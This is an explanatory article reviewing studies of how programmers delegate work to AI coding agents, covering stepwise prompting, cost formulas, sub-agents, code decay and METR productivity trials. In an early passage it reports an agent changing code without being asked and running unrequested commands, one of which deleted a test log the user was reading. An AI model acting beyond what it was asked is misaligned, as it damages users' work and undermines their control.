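Stepwise delegation took more effort, with 11.0 prompts per issue compared with 7.0 otherwise. Participants who used it also read existing code themselves more often, on 15 of 18 issues compared with 9 of 15 for the rest.

Working in steps probably helps because developers catch mistakes while there is still little code to examine. When a one-shot attempt fails, the developer has to understand a large change, the agent's reasons for it and any altered tests before fixing it.

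Working in steps also gives people more chances to supply what Kumar and colleagues call expert knowledge, meaning facts about the project that come from experience and appear in neither the issue nor the error output. One participant, for instance, told the agent that the project doesn't usually set an upper limit on a version number. Such facts appeared in 49% of prompts for new code and 65% of prompts for corrections, so people often seem to think of them only after seeing code that ignores them. They appeared in 64% of the code-changing prompts from people who worked in steps, compared with 47% from people who gave the agent the whole task at once.

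Participants chose their own strategy, so the study can't show how much of the difference in success comes from working in steps. One said they trusted the agent with "very contained" issues but guided it through those that involved several parts of the project. If others did the same, participants delegated the easier issues in one shot and still succeeded less often with them. But people who knew their project well also supplied expert knowledge more often, and they may have been better at solving issues by any method. Some participants switched from one shot to steps when the result was incomplete, which makes the comparison even less clear.

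The sample is also small. Kumar and colleagues don't give the counts behind the 83% and 38%, but if the 29 issues were split about equally, a single issue would move either figure by about seven points. Only three of the 19 participants had used Cursor before. All of them worked for a company that promotes AI tools, and they judged their own success. Kumar and colleagues ran no significance tests and warn against generalising. The result is decent evidence that new users of a 2025 agent did better when they worked in steps, but the gap could be very different with today's agents.

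The agent changed code after 38% of the prompts that did not ask for a code change. It also sometimes ran commands nobody had requested, and in one session this deleted a test log the participant was reading. So it can help to state where a piece of work ends, for example by telling the agent to write `discount_for` and leave order entry alone.

### Long plans, short prompts

Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) found in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* that more experienced users of agents also work in small steps. Between August and October 2025, they observed 13 developers for 45 minutes each and surveyed another 99, all with at least three years of professional experience. The 13 observed developers worked on their own tasks with their usual tools, most often Cursor and Claude Code, running models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.

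Eleven of the 13 participants were doing more than pure debugging, and all eleven kept control of the design. Eight wrote the plan themselves, two revised a plan the agent had drafted, and one wrote a plan and had the agent polish it. In the survey, 50 of the 99 respondents mentioned that they drove the architecture and design requirements.

Two of the observed developers had built plans of 70 and 71 steps with an agent's help, but neither ever asked it to carry out more than six steps at once. Across all 13 developers, the median was 1.8 steps per prompt. The largest single request had 13 steps and came from a developer who was generating an API and its tests.

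A developer adding a scoring feature to an annotation tool gave the agent the whole plan but asked it to do only a small part of the work. In the prompt, the developer described how the finished feature should behave, listed three steps, and told the agent to "do just step 1 now". This left the developer only a small change to check, and the agent could design the data type in step 1 to suit the keyboard shortcuts in step 2. An agent given one step at a time without the plan may make choices that get in the way of later steps.

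The steps in these figures vary in size. One researcher counted to-do items, instructions and questions by hand, so "rename this variable" and "add a login page" would each count as one step. Huang and colleagues didn't compare the results of small and large prompts, and people may be more careful when someone is watching. The study shows how experienced developers chose to work, which is weaker evidence than a test of whether their choices were good ones.

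One developer surveyed said that tasks had needed to be quite small a few months earlier, but that newer models were surprisingly good at larger ones.

### How large should a piece be?

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why the best amount of work per prompt depends on the model. Suppose a task has *n* steps, and the agent takes *s* minutes on each step and gets it right with probability *p*. If any step is wrong, the programmer discards the run and the agent repeats all of it.

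With one-shot delegation, an attempt takes *ns* minutes plus *c* minutes for a final review. It succeeds only if all *n* steps are right, which has probability *p*ⁿ. Something that succeeds with probability *q* takes 1/*q* attempts on average, so the expected time is:

```
one-shot:  (n × s + c) / p^n
```

With stepwise delegation, each step takes *s* minutes plus *k* minutes of review, and only a failed step has to be repeated:

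```
stepwise:  n × (s + k) / p
```

For example, a task might have 10 steps, each needing 2 minutes of work, with 4 minutes to review a single step or 10 minutes for a final review. If the agent gets 85% of steps right, a one-shot attempt succeeds only about 20% of the time, and one-shot delegation takes 152 minutes on average, compared with 71 for stepwise delegation. At 95%, one-shot takes 50 minutes and stepwise takes 63. The two take the same time when accuracy per step is about 93%.

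The programmer can also group several steps into one prompt. Suppose a review takes 3 minutes 20 seconds plus 40 seconds for every step it covers, which agrees with both review times above. The expected minutes for the whole task are then:

| Chance of getting a step right | 1 step per prompt | 2 steps | 5 steps | All 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 71 | **60** | 75 | 152 |
| 90% | 67 | **53** | 56 | 86 |
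| 95% | 63 | 48 | **43** | 50 |
| 99% | 61 | 44 | 35 | **33** |

With the weaker models, giving two steps per prompt works better than giving one step at a time or the whole task at once. At 95% reliability per step, five steps per prompt is best, and giving the whole task at once is best only at 99%. A modest gain in reliability per step has a large effect on the best prompt size because the chance of getting every step right is the reliability per step raised to the power of the number of steps.

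One-shot delegation can be faster here only because its single review takes 10 minutes, while the ten separate reviews take 4 minutes each, or 40 in total. If a programmer examined the final diff as thoroughly as the separate steps, that review would also take 40 minutes, and one-shot delegation would be slower at every value of *p* below 1. Part of the time it saves may therefore come from skipped checking.

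The model assumes that steps succeed or fail independently and that reviews catch every error. In practice, an agent that misunderstands a task tends to get several steps wrong together. For the same average reliability, clustered errors make a perfect run more likely than the formula predicts, which favours one-shot. Missed errors could favour either method. A programmer may overlook more errors in a long diff, but a programmer who reviews only the current step may not notice that it has broken an earlier step.

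People also rarely start over. Kumar and colleagues' participants rejected the agent's code only 10% of the time and usually asked for corrections, so a failed one-shot run would waste less time than the calculation assumes. The calculation also treats a minute of the agent's time like a minute of the programmer's. If the programmer does other work while the agent runs and only review time matters, the break-even point between one prompt and ten falls from about 0.93 to 0.86. The calculation also leaves out the time needed to divide the task, and including it would weaken the case for small pieces.

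### When agents divide the work

More capable models get more steps right, so people can hand over larger pieces of work. Models still have trouble with difficult tasks. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) tests whether agents can make changes that a project's maintainers would be willing to merge, and gives no points to a solution that fails an essential requirement. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, says people still have to step in because models struggle to infer what the user intends, respect unstated constraints, and foresee the long-term consequences of a change.

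Agents can now also divide a task themselves. During the work, the main agent decides whether to start sub-agents and what to give each one. Sub-agents are further copies of the agent with their own instructions and context. In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with Codex on GPT-5.4, Claude Code on Claude Opus 5, and Kimi Code on Kimi K3. Each agent attempted 354 tasks twice, once with sub-agents allowed and once without.

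| Share of tasks solved | Codex, alone → with sub-agents | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a single issue (SWE-bench Verified, 100 tasks) | 71% → 71% | 83% → 59% | 77% → 59% |
| Long series of dependent changes (LoopsBench, 28 tasks) | 21% → 25% | 7% → 21% | 25% → 25% |

Dividing up the work did not help with small tasks, and two of the three agents did much worse when they could divide it. On the longest tasks it helped a little. Claude Code solved four more tasks and Codex one more, though each agent had only one attempt per setting. All three agents also passed a larger share of the individual tests on LoopsBench when they had sub-agents, by 3 to 6 percentage points.

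Working in parallel rarely saved time. Average running time went up for all three agents, and they used 1.4 to 3.3 times as many tokens. Codex used 24 million tokens per solved task with sub-agents and 8 million without them.

Li and colleagues read all 1,062 runs that allowed sub-agents and found 804 coordination failures. Some resemble problems in badly organised human projects. When Kimi Code rebuilt a library called verifiers, it assigned five sub-agents to parsers, scripts, documentation, examples and a mock client, but none to the core module. The result passed none of the tests. In another project, one sub-agent wrote a function that returned file permissions as a number, while another wrote tests that expected text such as "755".

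But such gaps were rare. In 16 of the failures, part of the work had no owner, and in 5, there was no agreement about how the parts should fit together. Sub-agents writing to the same or related files caused 213. In another 166, the main agent divided the effort badly, usually by starting so many sub-agents that it ran out of time. It started, stopped or collected work at the wrong moment in 166 more. For example, Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild a program for processing genetic sequences. After 17 minutes, it handed 22 commands to 20 sub-agents and waited for all of them to finish, assuming they had two hours. Only two reported back, and the program passed 92 of 440 tests.

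Sub-agents helped when their work was clearly separate. While rebuilding a text-extraction library, Kimi Code wrote the central algorithm itself and gave eight sub-agents the surrounding files and checks. It finished in under 8 minutes, compared with 12 when it worked alone. Codex also benefited on one task when it and a sub-agent each built a version of a game environment and Codex combined the better parts.

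Most of these failures concern boundaries, such as which files a worker may change or how much time it has. A programmer who lets an agent divide the task can still set these boundaries and write the acceptance tests for the whole result. For customer discounts, the programmer could specify the inputs and outputs of `discount_for`, let only one sub-agent edit order entry, and require that last year's invoices reprint unchanged. Nobody gave such guidance in Li and colleagues' runs, so the runs don't show how many of the failures it would prevent. Li and colleagues advise turning sub-agents on selectively, for long tasks with independent parts.

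### Code that decays step by step

Even well-chosen steps can produce a badly built program. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) gave agents 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight stages. An agent builds a program for the first stage, then extends its own code for each later one, without knowing the later stages in advance. The descriptions cover only what the program should do, and the tests are hidden. At each new stage, the agent has its earlier code but no memory of writing it.

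In one problem, the agent writes a tool that searches source code, at first only in Python files. Later stages add JavaScript and C++, searches for structural patterns, automatic fixes, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent that spreads its assumptions about Python throughout the program has to rewrite a great deal each time a stage adds a language. It can avoid this by hiding those assumptions in a single module, as Parnas recommended.

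None of the 15 models tested solved a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the 196 stages. Those tests include the ones from earlier stages, so an early mistake can make later stages fail. When Orlanski and colleagues counted only the tests for the current stage, GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of the stages.

They also measured the quality of the code. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Structural erosion is the extent to which a program's complexity has collected in a few overgrown functions. Each function gets a weight:

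```
weight = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)
```

Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a function, so it rises with each condition or loop. Erosion is the share of total weight in functions with complexity above 10. Suppose a program has four functions of 25 lines with complexity 4, and one of 100 lines with complexity 16. The small functions weigh 20 each and the large one weighs 160, so erosion is 160 out of 240, or 67%.

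The agents' programs had an average erosion of 68%, compared with 34% for 473 Python projects from GitHub. Average verbosity was 44% for the agents' programs and 19% for the GitHub projects. Erosion increased during 77% of the agents' attempts, and verbosity increased during 75.5%. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 as the model added nearly identical branches for one option after another.

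The GitHub projects had different tasks, and their maintainers had time to tidy up, so the comparison doesn't show that people would have written better code under the benchmark's conditions. The increase within the agents' own attempts is stronger evidence. This increase fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that agents copy the code nearest to their task, because they would then copy an awkward early choice in later code.

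Orlanski and colleagues tried two prompts that asked for better code: one listed bad habits to avoid, and the other required a written plan first. Both made the code cleaner from the start, but it usually still got worse at about the same rate. On average, the share of stages that passed every test fell by 2.4 percentage points with the list and by 3.6 with the plan.

Newer models have improved only slightly on these problems. On the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering*, GPT-6 Astra passes every test at 16.3% of the stages, three stages more than GPT-5.5. Its erosion in that run was 56%. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Dex Horthy* (2026) reports 33% for the models Fable and Sol, but that figure isn't comparable because it comes from only six of the problems, with 30 stages. Horthy, who ran that test, also says that his company, HumanLayer, let agents build software with little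 supervision for three or four months and ended up abandoning 30,000 to 40,000 lines of code. HumanLayer sells tools for supervising agents, so he has a commercial interest in this result.

In SlopCodeBench, nobody reads the code between stages or corrects its design, as a careful programmer would when delegating in steps. It still shows that a series of prompts about behaviour won't reliably produce a sound structure. The programmer can add tasks that change only the structure, such as "Move every discount rule into the discount module without changing any results". The script that compares last year's invoices can help check the results, but someone still has to read the code to see whether the rules are now in one place.

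## Deciding which tasks to give to the assistant

After dividing a task into pieces, a programmer decides which ones to give to the assistant. The wholesaler's programmer might have an agent code the screen for editing discount rates but write the rounding rule by hand. To choose well, programmers need to estimate reasonably well how long each option will take, and experiments suggest that they often guess wrong.

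### Comparing the costs

A programmer who hands over a piece of work spends *w* minutes writing the prompt and *r* minutes reviewing the result. The assistant succeeds with probability *p*, and a failure costs the programmer a further *f* minutes. Doing the work by hand takes *d* minutes. On average, handing it over saves time when:

```
w + r + (1 − p) × f < d
```

Suppose the prompt takes 5 minutes and the review takes 15. After a failure, the programmer spends 10 minutes undoing the changes and then does the work by hand, so *f* is *d* + 10. The condition becomes:

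```
20 + (1 − p) × (d + 10) < d
p > 30 / (d + 10)
```

If the wholesaler wants invoices as PDF files and the programmer has never used a PDF library, the work might take an hour by hand. Handing it over then saves time on average when *p* is above 30/70, or about 0.43, even if the assistant fails more often than it succeeds. A familiar change that takes 25 minutes by hand is worth handing over only when *p* is above 30/35, or about 0.86. The programmer should do anything that takes 20 minutes or less, because the prompt and the review alone take that long.

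The table shows the lowest worthwhile chance of success under these assumptions, and again after changing one of them.

| Time by hand | As above | Review takes 30 minutes | An hour lost after each failure, not 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 0.86 | Never worthwhile | 0.94 |
| 60 minutes | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 120 minutes | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.44 |

Unfamiliar work takes longer by hand, but it is usually harder to review too, so the advantage of giving it to the assistant is smaller than the first column of results suggests. The last column describes a programmer who keeps rewording the prompt for an hour before giving up. Stopping sooner makes more tasks worth trying. If a short follow-up prompt fixes a failed attempt, recovering can also take much less time than doing the work by hand.

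In the survey for *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), 21% of respondents mentioned the effort of prompting and steering an agent, and 18% mentioned the effort of verifying its output. One respondent wrote that at some point prompting and reviewing take more time than the agent saves.

The formula doesn't account for what a programmer learns by doing the task. Suppose the assistant has an 80% chance of success with the PDF work. Handing it over takes 34 minutes on average, 26 minutes less than doing it by hand. But a programmer who does it by hand may learn enough to do similar work in 25 minutes, 9 minutes less than handing it over again. Over three more such jobs, that would save 27 minutes, slightly more than the extra 26 spent on the first. If there will never be another PDF job, the programmer loses nothing by not learning how to do it.

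It also leaves out how the work feels. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, respondents' ratings of the mental load of working with agents were almost unrelated to the hours they reported saving (correlation 0.11). One wrote, "I do more, but my brain gets much more tired". Others may enjoy the work more with an agent and accept a slower result.

The formula counts only the programmer's minutes, so a programmer who sits and waits for the agent should add the wait to the left-hand side. It also omits later maintenance, which will take extra time months after the review if the agent's code is harder to change than the programmer's would have been.

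### Knowing the next step

How long a piece of work takes by hand depends largely on whether the programmer knows what to do next. Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022), in *Grounded Copilot*, based a theory of AI-assisted programming on this difference. They watched 20 people, 15 of them from universities, use GitHub Copilot on programming tasks for 20 to 40 minutes each.

In what Barke and colleagues call acceleration mode, the programmer knows the next step and uses the assistant to get there faster. In exploration mode, the programmer doesn't know how to proceed and uses the assistant to find options. Participants switched between the two within a single task. The researchers designed one task to bring out both modes by having participants first generate the Fibonacci sequence, which they all knew how to do, and then plot it with a library they didn't know well.

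People in acceleration mode mostly accepted short completions after glancing to check that they looked like the code they already had in mind. One participant rejected a 16-line suggestion after four seconds. Prompting and reviewing took almost no time in this mode, so the assistant can save time even on a line that takes ten seconds to type. In exploration mode, people wrote comments as prompts, compared up to ten suggestions, and ran the code to see what it did. These steps take longer, but people would also need more time to work out the problem alone.

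Participants usually reached acceleration mode by breaking the task into small parts they understood well. Knowing the algorithm mattered more than knowing the language. One participant was not very comfortable with Python but knew which steps the program needed, and could still use Copilot to write them quickly.

Trust also affected which tasks people gave to Copilot. Participants who were excited about it often let it lead before trying to solve the problem themselves. One of them made less progress than anyone else on the same task, and said afterwards that it might have been better to give Copilot smaller tasks and do the rest by hand.

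That participant had a poor mental model of the assistant. A programmer's mental model is what they expect the assistant to do well and how they expect it to fail. Programmers often describe these expectations with a comparison. One of Barke and colleagues' participants thought of Copilot as "an intelligent autocomplete". A developer surveyed by Huang and colleagues in 2025 treated an agent as "a smart kid that knows nothing about you and the outside world", and another compared it to a co-developer they could ask questions without being judged. Programmers who picture autocomplete will mostly hand over code they could have typed themselves, while those who picture a smart kid may hand over whole features but will expect to explain the background.

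Programmers also form expectations about how to recognise a good answer. When several of Copilot's suggestions called the same function, participants in Barke and colleagues' study took this as a sign that Copilot was confident. One participant relied on this sign to choose a method from a networking library they had never used. This is risky, because suggestions from one model can all contain the same mistake.

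### What developers thought agents were good for in 2025

A programmer can hand an agent a whole feature, so knowing the next step often means having a plan. In Huang and colleagues' survey, 28 respondents considered agents suitable for carrying out a well-defined plan and 2 did not. No respondent considered them suitable for vague or open-ended tasks, and 7 called them unsuitable.

These counts come from the 99 experienced developers' written answers about their latest task with an agent and the work they preferred to do with or without one. The researchers sorted the answers into 89 kinds of task and counted how many respondents considered agents suitable or unsuitable for each.

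| Kind of task | Suitable | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Small, simple tasks | 33 | 1 |
| Tedious, repetitive tasks | 26 | 0 |
| Boilerplate (standard code that differs little between programs) | 25 | 0 |
| Documentation | 20 | 0 |
| Writing tests | 19 | 2 |
| General refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) | 18 | 3 |
| Prototypes and small projects | 12 | 0 |
| General debugging | 12 | 8 |
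| High-level plans, such as the design of a project | 13 | 23 |
| Code that needs no changes or checks | 5 | 23 |
| Fitting into existing or old code | 3 | 17 |
| Complex tasks | 3 | 16 |
| Performance-critical code | 3 | 9 |
| Business logic and tasks that need domain knowledge | 2 | 15 |
| Security-critical code | 2 | 5 |

Most of the pattern fits the comparison of effort. Boilerplate is slow to type, easy for a model to get right, and quick to review because it looks much the same everywhere. Business logic often depends on unwritten knowledge, which makes the prompt longer and the model less likely to succeed.

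The table doesn't show how much time anyone saved. A simple task may suit an agent and still be quicker to do by hand. Developers may also call a task complex because the agent failed at it, which would make the count for complex tasks partly circular. Size alone is a poor reason to keep a task from an agent. One developer the researchers observed had used agents to move a project to React, a library for building user interfaces, in three days instead of an estimated two weeks. Huang and colleagues suspect this worked because React is so common and the agent had earlier code to follow.

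The 99 respondents mentioned whatever came to mind, so the counts can't be read as percentages of respondents. Huang and colleagues also recruited them through GitHub projects connected with AI, so they probably liked agents more than most developers do. The answers date from 2025, and models have improved a lot since then. The counts for complex tasks and existing code are probably the most out of date, because those tasks depend most on what the model can do, though even a better model has no access to unwritten business rules.

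### Why developers keep tasks for themselves

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. The researchers recruited people in August and September 2026 through social media, referrals and Prolific, a platform that pays people to answer surveys. They removed 380 of the 583 submissions, including 251 completed suspiciously fast. Half of the remaining respondents used agents every day, 79% used Claude Code, and the median respondent had used agents for a year. About 64% lived in the United States. The researchers sought a range of practices rather than a representative sample.

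Respondents could choose several reasons for working without an agent:

| Reason | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Doing the task themselves would be faster or easier | 59% |
| They wanted to understand the problem deeply or practise a skill | 51% |
| Guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than the task | 38% |

The reasons in the top and bottom rows compare costs. About half of the respondents chose the reason in the middle row, learning, which the formula leaves out. The survey counted how many people chose each reason, so it doesn't show how often they acted on it.

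Wu, Wermke and colleagues also asked how much independence respondents gave agents in 11 kinds of work, on a scale from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). The share answering 4 or 5 was highest for testing (53%) and documentation (51%), and lowest for security and compliance (39%) and planning (34%). These results roughly match those of Huang and colleagues from a year earlier, but the differences between kinds of work are small.

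Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in the ratings, while differences between kinds of work accounted for only 2.1%. The remaining 70.3% includes measurement error and individual preferences, such as trusting an agent with tests but not with documentation. The categories were also broad, so a test for a discount and a test for a bank transfer both counted as testing, although a sensible developer might treat them differently. The specific task may therefore still matter, but a general list of suitable activities will be a poor guide to what a particular developer hands over.

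Nobody measured whether the 59% who said they would be faster alone were right. Testing that means timing people with and without AI.

### Slower with AI, but convinced otherwise

METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, ran such a test in early 2025, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed real issues they wanted to fix and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each issue. They completed 246 issues, averaging two hours each. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

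Issues took the developers 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts' predictions were no better, with economists expecting a time saving of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

This is poor calibration, a mismatch between what programmers expect of the assistant and its measured performance. Developers didn't have to use AI when it was allowed, so if they had used it only where it saved time, they would have been no slower on average than without it. The slowdown therefore reflects their choices about when to use AI as well as the weaknesses of the tools.

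The developers may also have had other reasons for using AI. Some said that being in an experiment had led them to overuse it, but those who reported using it normally slowed down by a similar amount. Some found the work less effortful with AI, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study ended. People may reasonably accept slower work that feels easier, but these developers thought AI was also making them faster.

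The recordings and interviews suggest that some of the time went to AI code that developers didn't use. They accepted fewer than 44% of the changes Cursor generated, and often reviewed or tested the others before rejecting them. One developer spent at least an hour using AI to try to resolve an issue, then threw the code away and wrote it by hand. Another compared the AI to a new contributor who doesn't know the right place to make an edit.

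Developers slowed down more with AI on kinds of work they knew well, which fits the comparison of effort. One who had never used Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at points such as saving a change) estimated that an issue involving them would have taken three more hours without AI. Another said that an agent could not do better than the dedicated maintainer of a very specialised part of the code. Becker and colleagues call the evidence for this difference in slowdown moderate, since dividing 246 issues into groups leaves few in each.

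The developers overestimated how much AI would help with all of the issues, but they knew roughly which ones suited it better. Where they expected AI to save at least a third of the time, it did not slow them down. The slowdown grew as the predicted saving shrank. With those tools, a developer could have avoided much of the loss by using AI only when the expected saving was large.

People sometimes underestimate how much AI speeds up their work. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts METR's trial with an earlier one, in which freelance developers using GitHub Copilot wrote a small web server 56% faster than those without it, but estimated their gain at only about 35%. That task was new, self-contained and precisely described, whereas METR's developers were changing large projects they knew well. People seem to expect a similar, moderate benefit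 in both situations, though two trials with different tools can't establish this.

### A second trial, with missing tasks

METR began a larger experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code. The results, published in February (METR, 2026), cover more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial.

| Group | Estimated change in time with AI | 95% interval |
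|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both estimates from the second trial suggest that AI saved time, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR also considers the results unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Among those who took part, between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting issues that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

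If those tasks were the ones AI helped with most, the trial underestimated how much time AI saved. METR thinks this is likely. It also thinks AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before. The pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour may also have discouraged some people from taking part. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did other work while waiting for one, found it hard to say how long any single task had taken.

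METR's argument depends on developers being able to tell in advance where AI will help. The blogger TFD (2026) checked this using METR's data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. AI saved about 12% of the time on tasks where developers had predicted it would save at least 60 minutes, and about 5% on the others.

This agrees with the first trial, where predictions also ranked issues in roughly the right order, but adds only a little support. TFD chose the 60-minute cut-off after some experimentation, partly because larger cut-offs seemed to produce larger differences, and didn't calculate how uncertain the two figures are. The gap could be due to chance. The cut-off also selects long tasks, since a developer can only expect to save an hour on a task that would take more than an hour without AI. Long tasks tend to gain more from AI because prompting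 and reviewing take up a smaller share of the time. A developer who simply gave AI the longest tasks might have done as well.

Together, the two trials suggest that developers can, to some extent, pick out tasks that suit AI. They are much worse at estimating how many minutes it will save, which they need to know when the choice between using AI and working by hand is close. A developer could improve these estimates by writing down a prediction before each task and comparing it with the time spent. To learn about AI's effect, they would also have to do by hand some tasks they would rather give to AI, which METR's participants no longer wanted to do.

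METR has since tried to avoid the problem of missing tasks by giving everybody the same one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly gave them one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The pilot compared two models, so it doesn't show when a person should work without AI. But a gap that large suggests that expectations formed with one model can soon be too low for the next.

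### Tasks nobody would do by hand

Comparing the assistant with doing a task by hand assumes that the programmer would otherwise do the task, but often they wouldn't. Respondents in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* described using agents largely for work outside their usual tasks, such as changes to unfamiliar code and jobs they would have put off.

For such tasks, the time spent using AI should be compared with the value of the result, not with the time the task would take by hand. Suppose the wholesaler's programmer thinks of a dashboard showing discounts by region. It would take ten hours to build by hand but is worth only half an hour of the programmer's time. If an agent can build it with 20 minutes of prompting and reviewing, the programmer gains the equivalent of 10 minutes, even though the apparent saving is nine hours and 40 minutes. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) calls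 something a "Cadillac task" if a person does it only because AI has made it quick and its value is much lower than the apparent time saving.

METR illustrates the general problem with an engineer who works eight hours a day, writing four documents and four pull requests that take an hour each. AI then halves the time for a pull request. The original work now takes six hours, a gain of 33%. But the engineer keeps working eight hours and writes four documents and eight pull requests, which would have taken 12 hours without AI. Measured on this new mix of work, the gain is 50%. The value of the work rises by somewhere between 33% and 50%, depending on how useful the extra pull requests are.

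The range becomes very wide when tasks differ more. In another of METR's examples, pull requests originally take five hours each and AI makes them five times as fast. The gain is 67% on the old work and 200% on the new. Epoch AI, a research group, has estimated how long engineers' AI-assisted output would have taken without AI. It similarly treats the time saved as an upper bound, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different.

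People's own reports show the same gap. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, asking separately about speed and value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the value question was worded. METR doubts even the lower figures. Seven people claimed on at least two questions that AI had made their work ten or more times as valuable. METR could examine the public output of two of them and judged that both had overstated the increase.

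METR's conclusion that the value gained lies between the two time measures also depends on people knowing which tasks AI speeds up. The engineer in the example moves towards pull requests because AI halves the time they take. Someone who wrongly believes that AI speeds up a task may do more of it and produce less value than before.

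## Timing help and intervention during a task

Once a programmer has decided what to hand over to an AI assistant, it still matters when each interrupts the other. An assistant's offer to tidy the code that calculates tax is unwelcome while the programmer is puzzling over a rounding rule, but it may be useful ten minutes later. A programmer who notices early that an agent is editing the wrong file has little to undo.

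### Predicting whether a suggestion is welcome

Every Copilot suggestion takes time to read, even if the programmer rejects it. In *When to Show a Suggestion?*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used the August 2022 version of Copilot and tried to hide the suggestions that weren't worth reading.

They compared the time a piece of code takes with and without a suggestion. This resembles the comparison for handing over a whole task, but on a scale of seconds. Showing a suggestion saves time on average when the chance *p* that the programmer accepts it is high enough:

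```
p > (v + t) / (w − e)
```

Here *v* is the time to read the suggestion, *t* the time waiting for it, *w* the time to write the code by hand, and *e* the time to edit the suggestion after accepting it. If reading takes 3 seconds, waiting 1, writing 20 and editing 4, Copilot should show the suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 4/16, or 25%.

Most of these times are hard to predict. The researchers' best model of reading time explained only 13% of the variation, so they predicted only whether a programmer would accept a suggestion, and hid suggestions that scored below a cut-off. They used two weeks of logs from 535 Copilot users at Microsoft, who had seen about 169,000 suggestions and accepted roughly a fifth. One model used only the code and the programmer's recent behaviour, so Copilot could skip generating a suggestion for someone who had, for example, rejected the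 last 30. A second model scored the suggestions that Copilot did generate.

On past data, one setting would have hidden 25.3% of suggestions, and programmers had rejected 94.7% of those. If the same number had been hidden at random, programmers would have rejected about 77.5% of them. A stricter setting would have hidden 52.9% of suggestions, of which programmers had rejected 91.3%. Although that rate is only 3.4 percentage points lower, the stricter setting would have removed about a fifth of the suggestions programmers accepted, compared with 6% for the milder one.

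For the 21 programmers who had labelled their own activities in the earlier Copilot study, adding those labels raised the accuracy of the predictions from 61.9% to 83.6%. An editor's logs don't contain these labels, so a tool has to guess what the programmer is doing.

Designing a tool to maximize acceptance is also risky. The first few words of a solution are more likely to be right than the whole solution, so the tool may offer fragments. Mozannar and colleagues tested this on 164 Python problems with known solutions. When the prompt already included some of the solution, their model gave its highest score to a piece from the first fifth of the solution in more than 60 problems. In at least 40, that piece was a single token.

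GitHub later built a minimal version of the filter into Copilot. The study didn't test whether the filter makes programmers faster. It also counted every rejected suggestion as useless, although programmers may still get ideas from suggestions they reject.

### Help that nobody asked for

A chat assistant that acts unasked can interrupt with a whole message or a change to the file. *Assistance or Disruption?* tested this on 18 computer science students, who wrote small Python programs with assistants built on GPT-4. The two versions that acted unasked could interrupt at six kinds of moment, such as when the student ran the program, pasted several lines, or did nothing for 30 seconds.

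The AI assistant stepped in 398 times. Students used the help in 53% of cases, ignored or missed it in 35%, and found it disruptive in 12%. The help worked best when students had just finished something. Finishing a block of code was the exception, because the assistant then sent too many messages, often just to acknowledge the code, and students ignored about half of them.

Thirty seconds without typing was a poor signal for when to offer help. The researchers had chosen it as a sign of low mental workload, but students said they were usually thinking and wanted to try to solve the problem themselves first. Comments were also ambiguous, because students often welcomed help after writing one, but one participant used them as notes to self rather than instructions.

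Eighteen of the disruptions happened while students were writing planned code and only four during debugging, although debugging made up about a quarter of all interactions. A student who is typing already knows the next step, whereas one who has just seen an error message is waiting for information.

Students rated disruption on a scale from 1 to 7, giving 1.56 to the assistant that waited for prompts, 4.61 to the basic proactive version, and 3.78 to a proactive version that also showed where in the file it was working. They took about 19 seconds to take in each response from the proactive versions, compared with 34.5 seconds for the one that waited, but they didn't finish significantly sooner.

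A randomised experiment in *Need Help?* (2024) had more favourable results. Proactive assistants generally increased the number of tasks people completed, though the timing of suggestions still mattered. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites a study of 65 people, apparently the same experiment, in which preference reached 90% for an assistant that took the programmer's state into account and 47% for a more persistent one.

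These experiments used short, set tasks. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead studied 15 professional developers doing their normal work for five days in May and June 2025. An assistant in the JetBrains editor Fleet offered them advice on code quality 229 times, at three kinds of moment, including just after they committed a change (recorded it in the project's history).

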